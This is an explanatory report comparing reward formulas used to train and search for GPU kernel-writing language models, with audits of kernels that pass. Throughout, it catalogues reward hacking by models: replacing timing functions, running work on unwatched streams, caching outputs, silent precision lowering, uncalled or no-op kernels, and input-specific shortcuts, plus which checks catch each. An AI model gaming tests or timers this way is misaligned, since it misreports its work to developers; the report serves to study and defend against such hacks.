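### KernelPro: a logarithm that guides a search

A false timing does less lasting damage when the reward doesn't train a model. KernelPro, a system from Amazon Web Services, uses its reward to guide a search. Gai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing CUDA like a Human*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write the kernels and arranged them in a tree, where each new kernel is an attempt to repair or improve an earlier one. The reward decides which branches get more attempts:

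- correct kernel: the natural logarithm of its speedup
- wrong output: −2
- crash or compilation error: −3

A kernel with a 2× speedup scores 0.69 and one with an 18× speedup scores 2.89, about four times as much rather than nine. A false 18× result would steer the search towards its branch and probably become the final answer for that task, but it wouldn't change Claude itself.

Gai and colleagues say that the gap between the scores keeps almost-correct code from outranking correct code, but this fails for very slow kernels. A correct kernel that runs below about 0.14× scores less than −2. One of the team's own searches, on a production kernel for training large models, started with a version that ran at 0.07× and so scored −2.66, worse than code with the wrong output. The search still reached 1.23× after 18 iterations, partly because its selection rule also favours branches it has rarely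 tried.

The team also claims that using measured speedup removes the risk of reward hacking. It does remove the risk that a model overrates its own answers, which could happen in the earlier search method that KernelPro builds on. But measured speedups can still be false, as they were in CUDA-L1. KernelPro produces up to 900 candidates per task, so there are many chances for a timing error to make one look fastest.

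Its reported speedups over eager mode are high, with geometric means of 2.42×, 4.69× and 5.30× on KernelBench's three levels. Capping each task's speedup at 100× lowers the Level 2 mean to 4.26×. If just two of the level's 100 tasks caused that drop, their speedups would have to average about 12,000×. Gai and colleagues attribute these results to very inefficient references, which is plausible given the KernelBench task whose output is always zero.

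### A learned score for code structure

CudaPerf, a July 2026 project from Iowa State University and Cisco, adds a reward for how the code looks. Its speed reward is a base-2 logarithm limited to the range −0.5 to 4. Code that doesn't compile gets −3, and wrong output loses up to 2 points, depending on how many tests fail. This effectively gives credit for compiling, because code that compiles but fails every test scores 1 point more than code that doesn't compile.

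In *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation*, a small neural network supplies the additional score. A program extracts 11 features from the source text, such as the pattern of memory accesses, the number of threads per block and the ratio of arithmetic to memory operations. The team trained the network to score the faster kernel higher in pairs of correct kernels for the same task, one from the fastest quarter and one from the slowest.

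The trainer adds this structural score to every attempt, including those that fail. If all 16 attempts in a group fail to compile, they all get −3 and differ only in the structural score, so the model learns from that score alone. This gives a weak model something to learn from, but the scoring network was trained only on correct kernels, so its scores for broken code may mean little.

A model could raise such a score without making its code faster, for example by adding useless arithmetic or choosing a thread count that the network scores highly. The program finds kernels by matching patterns in the text and averages the memory score over all of them, so a kernel with a good memory score could improve the average even if it never runs. AutoTriton's model learned to write uncalled kernels to pass a much simpler text check. The structural score also has no stated upper limit, so a wrong kernel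 with a high score might outrank a correct one.

The CudaPerf team doesn't report a test for this. It did train versions with each part of the reward alone. On BabelTower, a set of tasks that translate C programs into CUDA, the results were:

| Model | Correct | Mean speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, before training | 86% | 4.92× |
| Structural score only | 81% | 4.6× |
| Tests and speed only | 87% | 6.1× |
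| Both | 94% | 9.02× |

Training on the structural score alone made the model slightly worse on both measures, as one would expect if it learned to raise the network's score without improving the kernels. But the score helped when the team combined it with tests and timing. Tracking the structural score and the measured speed during training would help show whether the model gamed the score. A score that kept rising after the speed had levelled off would be a warning sign.

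On KernelBench, the team reports the same correctness rates and mean speedups for Kevin, o4-mini and the untrained Qwen3-32B as the Kevin paper. But the Kevin paper used a different set of tasks, and it gave the Qwen3-32B figures as results for QwQ-32B. These figures are therefore not a sound baseline for CudaPerf's own correctness rate of 93% and mean speedup of 6.41×.

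## The same kernels scored under every formula

The projects trained different models on different tasks, so their results are weak evidence about which formula works best. The formulas themselves are easier to compare, because anyone can apply them all to the same kernels. Suppose that the task is a convolution followed by a ReLU, and that a model gives one of these six answers:

- **Wrong:** the code compiles but returns wrong results.
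- **Slow:** custom kernels perform both operations correctly at 0.5×.
- **Copy:** PyTorch does all the work at 1×, perhaps with a throwaway kernel added to get past the checks.
- **Lazy:** a custom kernel performs the ReLU and PyTorch performs the convolution, at 1.05×.
- **Fused:** a single custom kernel performs both operations at 2×.
- **False 18×:** custom kernels perform both operations at 1×, but an undetected timing error makes them appear to run at 18×.

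The speedups are relative to eager mode. The scores below were calculated for this report from the published formulas, and no project reported them. They cover a single attempt, without credit from later turns. Where a cell has two values, the first applies if the project's checks catch the copy and the lazy kernel, and the second if they miss them.

| Formula | Wrong | Slow | Copy | Lazy | Fused | False 18× |
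|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin | 0 | 0.80 | 0 / 1.30 | 0 / 1.35 | 2.30 | 18.30 |
| AutoTriton | 0 | 1 | 0 / 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CUDA-L1, before clipping | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 2.00 | 18.00 |
| TritonRL, code | 0 | 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TritonRL, plan | 0 | 0.50 | 0 / 1.00 | 0 / 1.05 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Dr. Kernel, first formula | 0 | 1.50 | 0 / 2.00 | 2.05 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Dr. Kernel, revised formula | 0 | 2.50 | 0 / 2.00 | 2.05 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
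| CUDA Agent | −1 | 1 | −1 / 1 | −1 / 1 | 3 | 3 |
| AMDKernelVault | 0.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.78 | 2.90 |
| LEAP | −0.60 / −1.00 | +0.60 / +0.20 | −0.60 / +0.20 | −0.60 / +0.20 | +0.60 / +0.20 | +0.60 / +0.20 |

Some scores in the table depend on assumptions. CUDA Agent gives the fused kernel a 3 only if torch.compile runs the task at less than 1.9×; otherwise the score is 2. AMDKernelVault's reward has no term for fallbacks, so the copy gets the full score for a correct kernel. LEAP's rewards depend on the group, so the scores in its row are for one group of all six answers, in which every accepted answer passes on the first turn. Dr. Kernel's revised method also filters out most answers whose kernels take up little of the runtime, so the copy and the lazy kernel would have no effect on training despite their scores.

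A copy that the checks miss scores at least as high as the slow kernel under every formula except Dr. Kernel's revised one. Until a model can write fast kernels, preventing copying therefore depends more on the checks than on the formula.

The projects also test correctness with different numbers of inputs and different error tolerances, which the table does not account for. TritonRL and CUDA Agent compare outputs on five random inputs. Li and colleagues use 1,000 in *CUDA-L1* and say they found five insufficient. A kernel that fails on 1% of inputs passes five tests about 95% of the time but passes 1,000 only about once in 23,000 tries. Liu and colleagues at AMD allow a relative error of 0.01% in their default check for HIP kernels, while CUDA Agent's test allows about 1%. A slightly inaccurate kernel could therefore count as "fused" in one project and "wrong" in another.

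### How much each speedup is worth

The next table shows how much reward a correct custom kernel gains as it gets faster. It includes KernelPro's logarithmic formula, although that formula guides a search instead of training a model, because AMDKernelVault's reward uses a squared and capped logarithm.

| Speed term | 0.5× to 1× | 1× to 2× | 2× to 4× | 4× to 18× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw speedup (Kevin, CUDA-L1 before clipping) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 14.00 |
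| Capped at 3× (Dr. Kernel) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Capped at 2× (TritonRL's plan) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural logarithm (KernelPro) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.50 |
| Squared logarithm, capped at 4× (AMDKernelVault) | 0 | 0.38 | 1.13 | 0 |
| Fixed scores (CUDA Agent) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| No speed term (AutoTriton, LEAP) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the reward is raw speedup, 80% of its range between 0.5× and 18× lies above 4×, which real kernels rarely reach. In Liu and colleagues' tests of Dr. Kernel, only 3.0% of GPT-5's Level 2 answers reached 2×. Most of the range is therefore reached only on a few exceptional tasks or through timing errors.

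With a cap, all speedups above a certain point earn the same reward, whether they are real or false. In AMD's worked examples, a softmax kernel at 5.18× and a transformer layer at 9.13× both earn the maximum of 2.9. The AMD team considered this tradeoff worthwhile because the cap made late training more stable against noisy measurements above 15×.

A logarithmic reward is a compromise in which each doubling of speed earns the same amount. An 18× kernel still scores more than a 4× one, but by 1.5 instead of the 14 it would under a linear reward. The logarithm also rewards progress from 0.5× to 1×, which the AMDKernelVault and CUDA Agent formulas do not.

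Fixed scores concentrate the reward at a threshold. Improving a kernel's speedup from 1.05× to 1.06× raises its CUDA Agent score from 1 to at least 2, because the kernel now saves more than 5% of eager mode's runtime. The same improvement adds 0.01 under Kevin's formula and less than 0.001 under AMDKernelVault's. Near the threshold, CUDA Agent therefore gives the largest reward for a small measured improvement, whether it is a real gain or a timing error.

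LEAP's ranking ignores speed, so a 0.5× kernel that passes on the first turn beats a 2× kernel that passes on the second.

### One false timing among sixteen attempts

Scores alone don't show what a model learns, because the optimizer compares them within a group. Take 16 attempts at one task: a false 18×, three correct custom kernels at 1×, and twelve failures that don't compile. Under Kevin's formula, the calculation is:

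- scores: one 18.3, three of 1.3 and twelve of 0
- mean = 22.2/16 = 1.39
- standard deviation = 4.40
- advantage of the false 18× = (18.3 − 1.39)/4.40 = +3.85
- advantage of each correct 1× kernel = (1.3 − 1.39)/4.40 = −0.02
- advantage of each failure = (0 − 1.39)/4.40 = −0.32

The honest kernels gain nothing from being correct. The table applies the same GRPO calculation to every formula, although the projects use different optimizers. The last column shows how much of the group's total positive advantage goes to the kernel with the false timing.

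| Formula | False 18× | Each 1× kernel | Each failure | False timing's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin | +3.85 | −0.02 | −0.32 | 100% |
| CUDA-L1, before clipping | +3.86 | −0.07 | −0.30 | 100% |
| AMDKernelVault | +2.94 | +1.15 | −0.53 | 46% |
| Dr. Kernel, first formula | +2.89 | +1.18 | −0.54 | 45% |
| CUDA Agent | +2.89 | +1.18 | −0.54 | 45% |
| TritonRL, plan | +2.89 | +1.18 | −0.54 | 45% |
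| Dr. Kernel, revised formula | +2.62 | +1.35 | −0.56 | 39% |
| AutoTriton, LEAP and TritonRL's code | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 25% |

Three different formulas give identical advantages under GRPO. Dr. Kernel's first formula scores the failures, the honest kernels and the false timing at 0, 2 and 4. CUDA Agent scores them at −1, 1 and 3, and TritonRL's plan reward scores them at 0, 1 and 2. Each set of scores is evenly spaced, and GRPO's normalization removes the differences in starting point and step size. CUDA-L1's clipped reward would produce the same advantages if its running mean were 1 and its standard deviation 0.5.

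When the scores are evenly spaced, the honest kernels keep a positive advantage as long as failures outnumber false timings. Under Kevin's formula, a large enough false speedup makes their advantage negative even then. The threshold is 16.6× with three honest kernels in the group and 10.1× with eight, so a smaller timing error is enough as the model gets better at writing correct code.

No formula in the table gives the false timing a negative advantage. The choice of speed term only determines how much of the update the false timing accounts for.

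The projects' real optimizers keep this group's advantages in the same proportions but change how much the group counts relative to groups for other tasks. TritonRL and the AMD team subtract the group's mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. This scales all 16 advantages by the same factor, so the last column stays the same. Dr. Kernel compares each attempt with the average of the others, which gives +3.60, +1.47 and −0.67, again in the same proportions.

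CUDA Agent is harder to compare with the table because it uses a critic. If the critic predicted the group's average reward exactly, the proportions would match the table, but a real critic's estimate will have some error. LEAP modifies GRPO for multi-turn attempts. It reduces a positive advantage for the turns before the final one but applies a negative advantage in full to every turn.

### How each formula treats slow code

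A slow kernel can be a useful step towards a fast one, so training shouldn't discourage it too early. One way to compare the formulas is to put a correct 0.5× kernel in a group of 16 and ask how many of the other attempts must be fused 2× kernels before the slow one gets a negative advantage. If s is the slow kernel's score above a failure and f is the fused kernel's, the number must exceed 15 × s/f:

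| Formula | 2× kernels needed |
|---|---|
| CUDA-L1, before clipping | 4 |
| TritonRL, plan | 4 |
| Kevin | 6 |
| Dr. Kernel, first formula | 8 |
| CUDA Agent | 8 |
| Dr. Kernel, revised formula | 10 |
| AMDKernelVault | 12 |
| AutoTriton, LEAP and TritonRL's code | never |

(The remaining attempts are complete failures.)

CUDA-L1's formula gives slow code the least credit, which makes sense because its model could already write correct code for nearly every task before it was trained for speed. AMDKernelVault's formula is among those that give slow code the most credit, and its model started out failing most of the time. A formula that suits one stage of training may therefore be wrong for another.

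These figures don't distinguish a kernel at 0.5× from one at 0.01×. CUDA Agent and AMDKernelVault give both the same score. CUDA-L1 gives the slower one only 0.01, and counts code that takes more than 1,000 times as long as the reference as not running at all. This cutoff prevents training from reinforcing extremely slow code. Without it, such a kernel would receive a reward below 0.001, but if the other 15 attempts failed, GRPO would turn even that into an advantage of √15.

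### What happens to a hack that gets caught

Most of the projects give a detected hack the same score as an ordinary failure. In Kevin, AutoTriton, TritonRL and Dr. Kernel, that score is 0. In CUDA Agent, a fallback that calls a blocked PyTorch function should fail the test and get −1, the same as wrong output. CUDA-L1 apparently only reduces the reward of suspicious code.

Scoring a hack as a failure works well when the group contains honest successes. If a check catches the false 18× speedup in the example above, each of the three honest kernels gets an advantage of +2.08, and the hack gets −0.48, the same as the failures. Under Kevin's formula, catching the hack strongly reinforces three kernels that would otherwise have had little effect on training.

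Giving the hack the same reward as an honest failure doesn't work when the other 15 attempts all fail, because all 16 rewards are then equal and the model learns nothing from them. Scoring the hack below an honest failure would fix this. The hack would then get a normalized advantage of −3.87, and each failure would get +0.26.

The lower score matters most when detection is unreliable. In the earlier CUDA-L1 example, where a check catches 60% of lone hacks, the lower score would change a hack's average advantage from about +1.5 to 0.4 × 3.87 − 0.6 × 3.87, or about −0.8. The lower score therefore discourages hacking as long as the check catches more than half of hacks.

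MusaCoder comes closest to this, because a detected fallback scores less than code that gets part of the output right. AMDKernelVault's compile credit would have a similar effect if the team added a check that zeroed a hack's whole reward, because a genuine kernel with wrong output would still earn 0.4.

The drawback is that false alarms do more harm. If a check wrongly flags the only good kernel in a group of 16, scoring it as a failure wastes the attempt, but scoring it lower makes it the most strongly discouraged answer in the group. A harsher score is easier to justify when a program can confirm the problem, such as no custom kernel having run, than when a language model judges that a kernel does too little.

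### Disagreement over what counts as a hack

The lazy kernel's scores vary mostly because the projects disagree on whether it is a hack, rather than because of the arithmetic in their formulas. AutoTriton gives it the full reward, and Dr. Kernel's launch check accepts it. Kevin and TritonRL's judge both give it zero.

The results for AutoTriton's released model depend heavily on the definition. In Woo and colleagues' tests, it produced no valid answer for 89 of the 100 Level 2 tasks, with ten tries at each. Yet 30.6% of its Level 2 answers both passed Liu and colleagues' tests, including the launch check, and ran faster than PyTorch.

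The difference in metrics can't explain the gap. Woo and colleagues count tasks with at least one success in ten tries, while Liu and colleagues count individual answers. If only 11 of 100 tasks had any valid answer, at most 11% of the individual answers were valid, even if all ten tries succeeded on each of those 11 tasks. If the model behaved similarly in both tests, at least 20% of the answers would therefore pass the launch check and fail the judge. It may have behaved differently, because the number of turns differed.

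The definition can also change which model looks best. Woo and colleagues trained two versions of TritonRL, one fine-tuned on answers from DeepSeek-R1 and the other on answers from GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. These are the shares of Level 2 tasks with at least one suitable answer in ten tries:

| Model | Valid | Correct by tests alone | Correct and valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTriton | 11% | 94% | 1% |
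| Qwen3-8B, before training | 38% | 56% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31% | 79% | 14% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 39% | 81% | 15% |
| TritonRL, DeepSeek-R1 version | 63% | 77% | 23% |
| TritonRL, GPT-OSS version | 91% | 30% | 23% |

The DeepSeek-R1 version scores more than twice as high as the GPT-OSS version when only the tests count, but the two tie when answers must also be valid. The GPT-OSS version falls back on PyTorch much less often, so it fails on tasks where the DeepSeek-R1 version passes with a fallback.

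The projects also differ on library calls. CUDA Agent's rules require Nvidia's cuDNN library for convolutions. The LEAP team trained on CUDA Agent's tasks but prohibits such calls in its evaluation, arguing that library wrappers inflate pass rates. A convolution answer that follows CUDA Agent's rules would therefore break LEAP's.

Constant outputs cause a similar problem. TritonRL's checks are meant to reject code that hardcodes constants, so they would reject the zero-filling kernel that daVinci-kernel counts as a success.

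Much of this disagreement comes from different goals. Someone who wants a fast program should welcome a good library call, but someone training a model to write Triton has reason to forbid it. The disagreement makes published hacking rates hard to compare. For example, Dr. Kernel's rate of about 3% on Level 2 doesn't count the lazy answers that TritonRL's judge would reject.

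## What outside audits found in kernels that pass

Every reward formula depends on measuring whether the output is correct and how long the code takes. If either measurement is wrong, changing the weights doesn't help, and a cap only limits how much reward the error can add. Three projects from 2026 describe such errors in detail, but none studied the open reinforcement-learning models. Nvidia's *SOL-ExecBench* tested a system of AI agents, Zhang and colleagues tested seven general-purpose models, and Tehrani and colleagues trained a commercial model, GPT-5. Their hacking rates therefore don't apply to Kevin or CUDA Agent, though similar exploits might work there. Two other audits examined material that did come from the open projects, namely CUDA-L1's released kernels and Dr. Kernel's fine-tuning data.

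### What Nvidia's evaluation program rejected

The SOL-ExecBench team needed strong baselines for its 235 tasks, so it had agents optimize each task over several rounds and build on each other's solutions. Runtime checks and a language-model judge rejected 589 of the agents' submissions, or 14.5%:

| Exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Computing in lower precision | 259 | 6.4% |
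| Altering the timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Running work on streams the timer didn't watch | 100 | 2.5% |
| Returning cached outputs | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other | 29 | 0.7% |

The paper gives no error rate for the judge, so the total may include false alarms and miss some hacks.

In the crudest exploit, the generated code replaces the function that reports elapsed time with one that returns a tiny number. File permissions like CUDA Agent's don't prevent this, because the code changes the function in memory, not in the timing script. SOL-ExecBench checks the memory addresses of the important functions before and after each run.

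CUDA-L1's model had already found the stream and caching exploits during training, but one of the Nvidia agents' stream exploits was subtler. The code recorded a CUDA graph to replay during timing, but launched its kernel on a different stream from the one it was recording. The kernel ran once and left the correct answer in memory, but the recorded graph stayed empty, so the timer measured replays that did nothing. A programmer could easily make this mistake, and a speed reward would reinforce it even if it were unintentional.

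### When lower precision counts as cheating

Lower precision is the hardest exploit to classify because the code does perform the computation, and engineers often reduce precision to gain speed, whereas nobody has a good reason to alter the timer. The typical rejected submission converted 32-bit numbers to 16 bits, computed the result, and converted it back so that the output had the expected type.

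Rounding a number to the usual 16-bit format changes it by up to about 0.05%. An error of that size passes CUDA Agent's 1% tolerance but fails AMD's 0.01%. *SOL-ExecBench* permits lower precision if the input and output types match and the result meets a tight tolerance, so whether lowering precision counts as a hack depends partly on the benchmark's tolerance.

*The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) reports that tolerances are typically 10 to 1,000 times looser than a kernel's measured error. But tighter tolerances also reject good kernels. When Zhang and colleagues reduced their tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001, the share of Level 1 tasks that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%. Many of the rejected kernels had only summed long rows of numbers in a different order from PyTorch, which changes the rounding. Those kernels were mostly slow, so rejecting them raised the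 model's mean speedup on the tasks it still solved from 0.90× to 1.25×.

*MKEvolve* (2026) argues that the tolerance should depend on the number format, the operation, the size of the data and the input values. *SOL-ExecBench* sets most of its tolerances separately for each workload. It runs the reference repeatedly on random inputs to find the absolute error it needs to allow, then adds a 25% margin.

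### What a slow reference does to the reward

Zhang and colleagues had each model write five kernels per KernelBench task, without feedback, and counted the fastest correct one. They then made two corrections. They let the PyTorch reference use TF32, a faster but less precise mode that takes one line of code to turn on. They also tested each kernel on four versions of the inputs: unchanged, multiplied by 3, multiplied by 0.01, and with their signs flipped.

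Together, the corrections reduced GPT-5.5's mean speedup from 1.43× to 0.88×. On Level 2, the TF32 correction alone reduced it from 1.67× to 0.88×, and adding the hidden tests reduced it to 0.85×. On Level 1, which has more simple operations that don't use TF32, the hidden tests alone reduced it from 1.37× to 1.17×, and adding the TF32 correction reduced it to 0.90×. After the corrections, none of the seven models averaged more than 1× at any level.

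GPT-5.5's kernels still beat the faster reference on 53% of tasks. When the researchers repeated the test with 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch uses the fast hardware by default, their average speedup on Level 2 was 1.63×. The TF32 correction is also biased against kernels that keep full 32-bit precision, because it compares them with a faster but less precise reference.

A slow reference affects the reward formulas differently. Suppose that TF32 makes PyTorch four times as fast on some task. One custom kernel matches PyTorch's TF32 speed and another is 1.5 times as fast as that. These are their scores for a single attempt against each reference:

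| Formula | Slow reference: matching kernel | Slow reference: better kernel | TF32 reference: matching kernel | TF32 reference: better kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA-L1, before clipping | 4.00 | 6.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Kevin | 4.30 | 6.30 | 1.30 | 1.80 |
| Dr. Kernel, first formula | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| CUDA Agent | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| AMDKernelVault | 2.90 | 2.90 | 1.40 | 1.53 |

(CUDA Agent's scores assume that torch.compile runs at the same speed as eager mode.)

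With the slow reference, both kernels get the maximum score under the last three formulas, so those formulas don't reward improving on the matching one. Under CUDA-L1's raw speedup, the two kernels still get different scores. The slow reference multiplies every score in a group by four, but GRPO's normalization cancels that factor, so the training signal is unchanged even though the reported speedups are four times too high. The factor no longer cancels if some attempts slow the reference down themselves, as CUDA Agent's kernels may have done by turning TF32 off when they finished.

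*SOL-ExecBench* relies less on PyTorch's speed by scoring kernels against an estimate of the shortest time the hardware could take:

score = (baseline time − limit) / [(kernel time − limit) + (baseline time − limit)]

A kernel scores 0.5 if it matches the baseline and 1 if it reaches the limit. If the limit is 1 millisecond and the baseline takes 3, a kernel that takes 2 scores 0.67. Across the benchmark's workloads, a kernel's speedup over PyTorch had almost no correlation with how close it came to the limit. A time below the limit triggers a review, but a legitimate mathematical shortcut can also beat it, because the limit is estimated only from the sizes of the data.

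### Shortcuts that fit the test inputs

The most extreme result Zhang and colleagues found was a 374× speedup for ReLU. KernelBench draws this task's inputs from between 0 and 1, so there are no negative numbers for ReLU to set to zero. GPT-5.5's code returned the input unchanged if it had the exact dimensions used in the test, and ran a proper kernel for any other size. Flipping the signs of the inputs exposed the hack, which testing other sizes would have missed.

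Among the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch after both corrections, the model judges and a manual review identified four hacks:

- A kernel for hinge loss, a measure of classification error, multiplied its inputs by the wrong target values. The output is an average over about a billion entries, so the mistake barely changed it.
- A kernel for running products stopped as soon as the product rounded to zero, which always happened with the test inputs.
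- A kernel for an image-recognition model replaced a normalization with a constant that was right for typical inputs.
- An LSTM started from zeros instead of random numbers, which made it 2% faster.

The hinge loss error looks like an ordinary indexing bug, so the four cases are probably not all deliberate exploits. When Zhang and colleagues removed the test inputs from the prompts and had the models try again, the hacks disappeared. But they don't report having the models retry with the original prompts, and a second try alone might have fixed a simple bug.

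### Tasks whose answer is always zero

Better tests can't help when the task is faulty. Zhang and colleagues excluded three Level 2 tasks because their correct output is zero for every input. One normalizes the result of a convolution, which makes its mean zero, and then takes the mean. Another reduces each row to its largest value and subtracts the mean of that single number. The third is the task on which CUDA-L1 got its 120× speedup.

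GPT-5.5 recognized all three and returned zeros, which gave speedups of 71×, 34× and 235×. Including these speedups would raise its Level 2 geometric mean from 0.85× to about 0.98×. In an ordinary average over 100 tasks, they would add about 3.4×.

*KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the AutoTriton and CUDA-L1 teams) found that CUDA-L1's answer to the row-maximum task also stores the zeros and returns them on later calls. When the auditors created a new copy of the program, its store was empty and it returned nothing.

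### Six hacks from GPT-5's training

Tehrani and colleagues at Makora used an S-shaped reward with torch.compile as the baseline:

- correct kernel: reward = 1 / (1 + e^(0.8 − speedup))
- anything else: reward = 0

An extremely slow correct kernel earns 0.31, one that matches torch.compile earns 0.55, and one with a 2× speedup earns 0.77. A false 18× speedup earns almost exactly 1. In the earlier group with one false 18× speedup, three genuine 1× kernels and twelve failures, the false timing would get 42% of the positive advantage, about the same as under the capped formulas.

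Training raised the share of kernels that were correct on the first attempt from 43.7% to 77.0%, but the share that beat torch.compile rose only from 14.8% to 21.8%. The team attributes the smaller gain partly to the reward formula, which doesn't strongly favour speed.

Tehrani and colleagues identified six kinds of hack, none of which depends on the shape of the reward curve:

- **Baseline kernel:** the program calls PyTorch's own operation and runs no custom kernel.
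- **Identity kernel:** PyTorch does the work and a Triton kernel copies the result.
- **No-op kernel:** a Triton kernel adds zeros or multiplies by ones.
- **Unused output:** a kernel computes something that the program then ignores.
- **Ghost optimization:** the kernel is in a branch of the program that never runs.
- **Forgotten kernel:** the program defines a kernel but never calls it.

The first defence is static reachability analysis, which examines the code without running it. A program lists the kernels in the answer, then starts from the main class and follows every name the code refers to. If it never reaches a kernel, the reward is zero. GPT-5 then judges the answers that pass.

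Judging from the published descriptions, the analysis catches only two of the six by itself. It follows names, so it also finds a kernel in a branch that never runs. The checks used in Dr. Kernel and DRTriton catch more:

| Hack | Reachability analysis | Dr. Kernel's launch check | DRTriton's replacement test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | caught | caught | caught |
| Forgotten kernel | caught | caught | caught |
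| Ghost optimization | missed | caught | caught |
| Unused output | missed | missed | caught |
| Identity kernel | missed | missed | missed |
| No-op kernel | missed | missed | missed |

A program that relies on a copying kernel breaks when DRTriton's test disables that kernel, so the test wrongly counts the copy as useful work. Makora's judge is meant to catch such cases, but the team does not report the judge's error rate or how often each hack occurred.

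### Audits of CUDA-L1 and Dr. Kernel material

In *KernelAudit*, Li and colleagues tested 241 of CUDA-L1's released kernels. Two passed, 148 failed and 91 were undecided. These results are less bad than they sound, because in 136 cases the audit found that a library did work the auditors required a custom kernel to do, which CUDA-L1's prompts don't forbid. The 25 kernels that failed the correctness tests are a more serious problem.

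The audit found no false timings, but this is weak evidence that there were none, because its check missed a hidden-stream exploit that the auditors had planted. For the 64 CUDA-L1 kernels with stable timings, the median speedup was 1.13×, compared with 1.41× in the published results. The auditors used a different setup, which may explain some of the gap.

Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, audited 2,638 kernels from the data used to fine-tune Dr. Kernel. They found at least one fault in 62.1%, and 39.5% failed checks that involve no numerical tolerance. Most of the kernels that failed these checks returned an ordinary number where PyTorch returns infinity or NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid calculation). This can hide errors from an engineer, but it matters only for unusual inputs. Without that check, the 39.5% falls to 8.7%,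 which is a better estimate of how many are plainly broken. One matrix-multiplication kernel got its 4× speedup by reusing the same memory for every result, so each call overwrote the previous answer.

Dr. Kernel's models may have picked up the same faults from these examples, but the audit didn't test the trained models.

### Where to make each repair

The reward formula is at fault when it favours the wrong kernel even though the measurements are accurate. Examples include credit for code that only compiles, equal scores for lazy and thorough kernels, and a cap that removes the incentive for further speed. Altered timers, hidden streams, cached outputs and kernels that do no useful work come from faults in the tests and timer. Outputs that are always zero and inputs that make an operation unnecessary are faults in the tasks. A slow reference is a fault in the task or in how the evaluation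 program runs it. Precision problems need fixing in both the task and the tests, because the task has to state how much error is acceptable before a test can enforce that limit.

*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs each kernel inside a working AI system and measures the system's response time and accuracy from a separate process. Any work a kernel hides then either slows the response or corrupts the output, and a stale cached result causes errors in later calculations. This test would probably be too slow to run on every attempt in most training, but it could be used to check the final kernels.
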